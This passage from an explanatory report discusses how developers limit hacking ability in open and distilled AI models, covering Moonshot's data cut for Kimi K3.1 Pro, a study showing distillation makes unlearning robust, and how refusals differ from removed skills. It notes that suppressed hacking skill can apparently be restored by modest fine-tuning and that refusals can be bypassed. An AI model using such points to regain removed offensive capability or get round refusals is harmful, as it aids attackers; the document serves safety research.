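Moonshot removed security material from both places and kept the general programming tasks. It did this because no one can withdraw a model once its weights are public. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as saying it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

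The cut removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth, but it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. A model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker who can choose among many targets. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so the cut did little to limit what attackers can download.

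Most of the gain in hacking skill remained without the security material, so it probably came from general skill at programming and at long tasks with tools. This seems to conflict with the poor results of SWE-agent-LM. The results may differ because K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters and was trained on tasks from hundreds of fields, while SWE-agent-LM is a small model with narrow training. If general skill is enough for a large model, a developer could distill only a teacher's programming ability and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

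These scores don't measure refusal rates, although a model that solves 81% of exploit tasks can't be refusing many of them. Moonshot's comparison shows that a developer's choice of data changes how well a model hacks, even when the starting model and presumably most of the training are the same. It isn't a distillation experiment, but two companies could likewise distill the same teacher and produce students with different hacking ability by including or leaving out security work.

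### Removing a skill compared with training a refusal

A model that refuses to write an exploit may still know how, and anyone who gets past the refusal can use that skill. Removing the skill would be safer, if it's really gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can help with this under one condition.

The teacher was a small model trained only on English text, so it never learned Korean. It had two students, one that started with random weights and one that already knew both languages. Both were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on English and Korean text until they behaved almost exactly as it did, so both ended up poor at Korean.

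The researchers then fine-tuned both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen the language. The student that had known Korean recovered it quickly, so its weights had kept the skill even though its outputs had shown no sign of it. The same thing happened with arithmetic, using a teacher that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

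A developer's teacher model will usually have already learned the unwanted skill. Unlearning methods can suppress a skill, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a teacher, then distilled it into a student that started with random weights. The student was much harder to retrain in the missing skill. In some cases, retraining it was nearly as hard as training a model that had never seen the relevant data.

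Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_0 = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to erase. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when $\alpha = 0$ and keeps none of its weights when $\alpha = 1$. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the missing skill harder to recover but required more training to restore everything else. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning the skill as well as a new model trained without the unwanted data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computation.

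They also tested it on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and a benchmark called WMDP. The student relearned the material more slowly than a model that had only been through unlearning, but the student's average score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower. The researchers suspect this was because they distilled it on too little text. WMDP tests what a model knows, so a low score doesn't prove the model can't break into a system by trial and error.

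These results mean that a student can inherit its teacher's lack of a skill more easily than its teacher's refusals. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what its training provides, so it doesn't pick up skills the teacher lacks, but it does have to learn to refuse. Most students in published experiments, however, started from models already pretrained on a large part of the internet. Such a student could imitate a teacher that has no hacking skill and still keep its own hacking knowledge, which later fine-tuning could bring out.

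This makes the reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill look easy to undo. Moonshot left security material out of the later training, but it built the model on K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Someone with the means to fine-tune such a large model could probably restore much of the missing skill. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, 486 records were enough to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score by ten points, though on far easier tasks.

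Restoring the hacking skill would still take more work than editing refusals out of the weights. But removing the skill also stops a model from helping a company test its own network, which a model that refuses only attackers can still do. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open models can improve security by helping organizations inspect their own software, and reducing K3.1 Pro's hacking skill further would have made it worse at that.

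### Models that laboratories distill themselves

A laboratory that distills its own large model into a small one has options that someone copying a competitor's model lacks. It can query the teacher without external safeguards, deliberately have it write refusals, and see exactly what the student trained on. Since it is already planning to distill, it could also suppress a dangerous skill in the teacher before distilling, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

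A laboratory can train the student to refuse after distillation, as China Unicom did with DeepSeek's distilled models. Doing the same for hacking requests could make the student at least as strict as its teacher. One such model would disprove the claim that distillation always makes hacking-capable students more permissive, but it wouldn't show that the student had inherited its refusals, because they would come from the later training.

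Some laboratories, including Alibaba with Qwen3-8B, do not add a further stage of training after distillation. To compare such cases properly, a laboratory would report refusal rates on the same hacking requests, without filters, for the large model, the small model just after distillation, and the small model after any further safety training. The difference between the last two rates would show how much of the small model's caution its developer had deliberately added.
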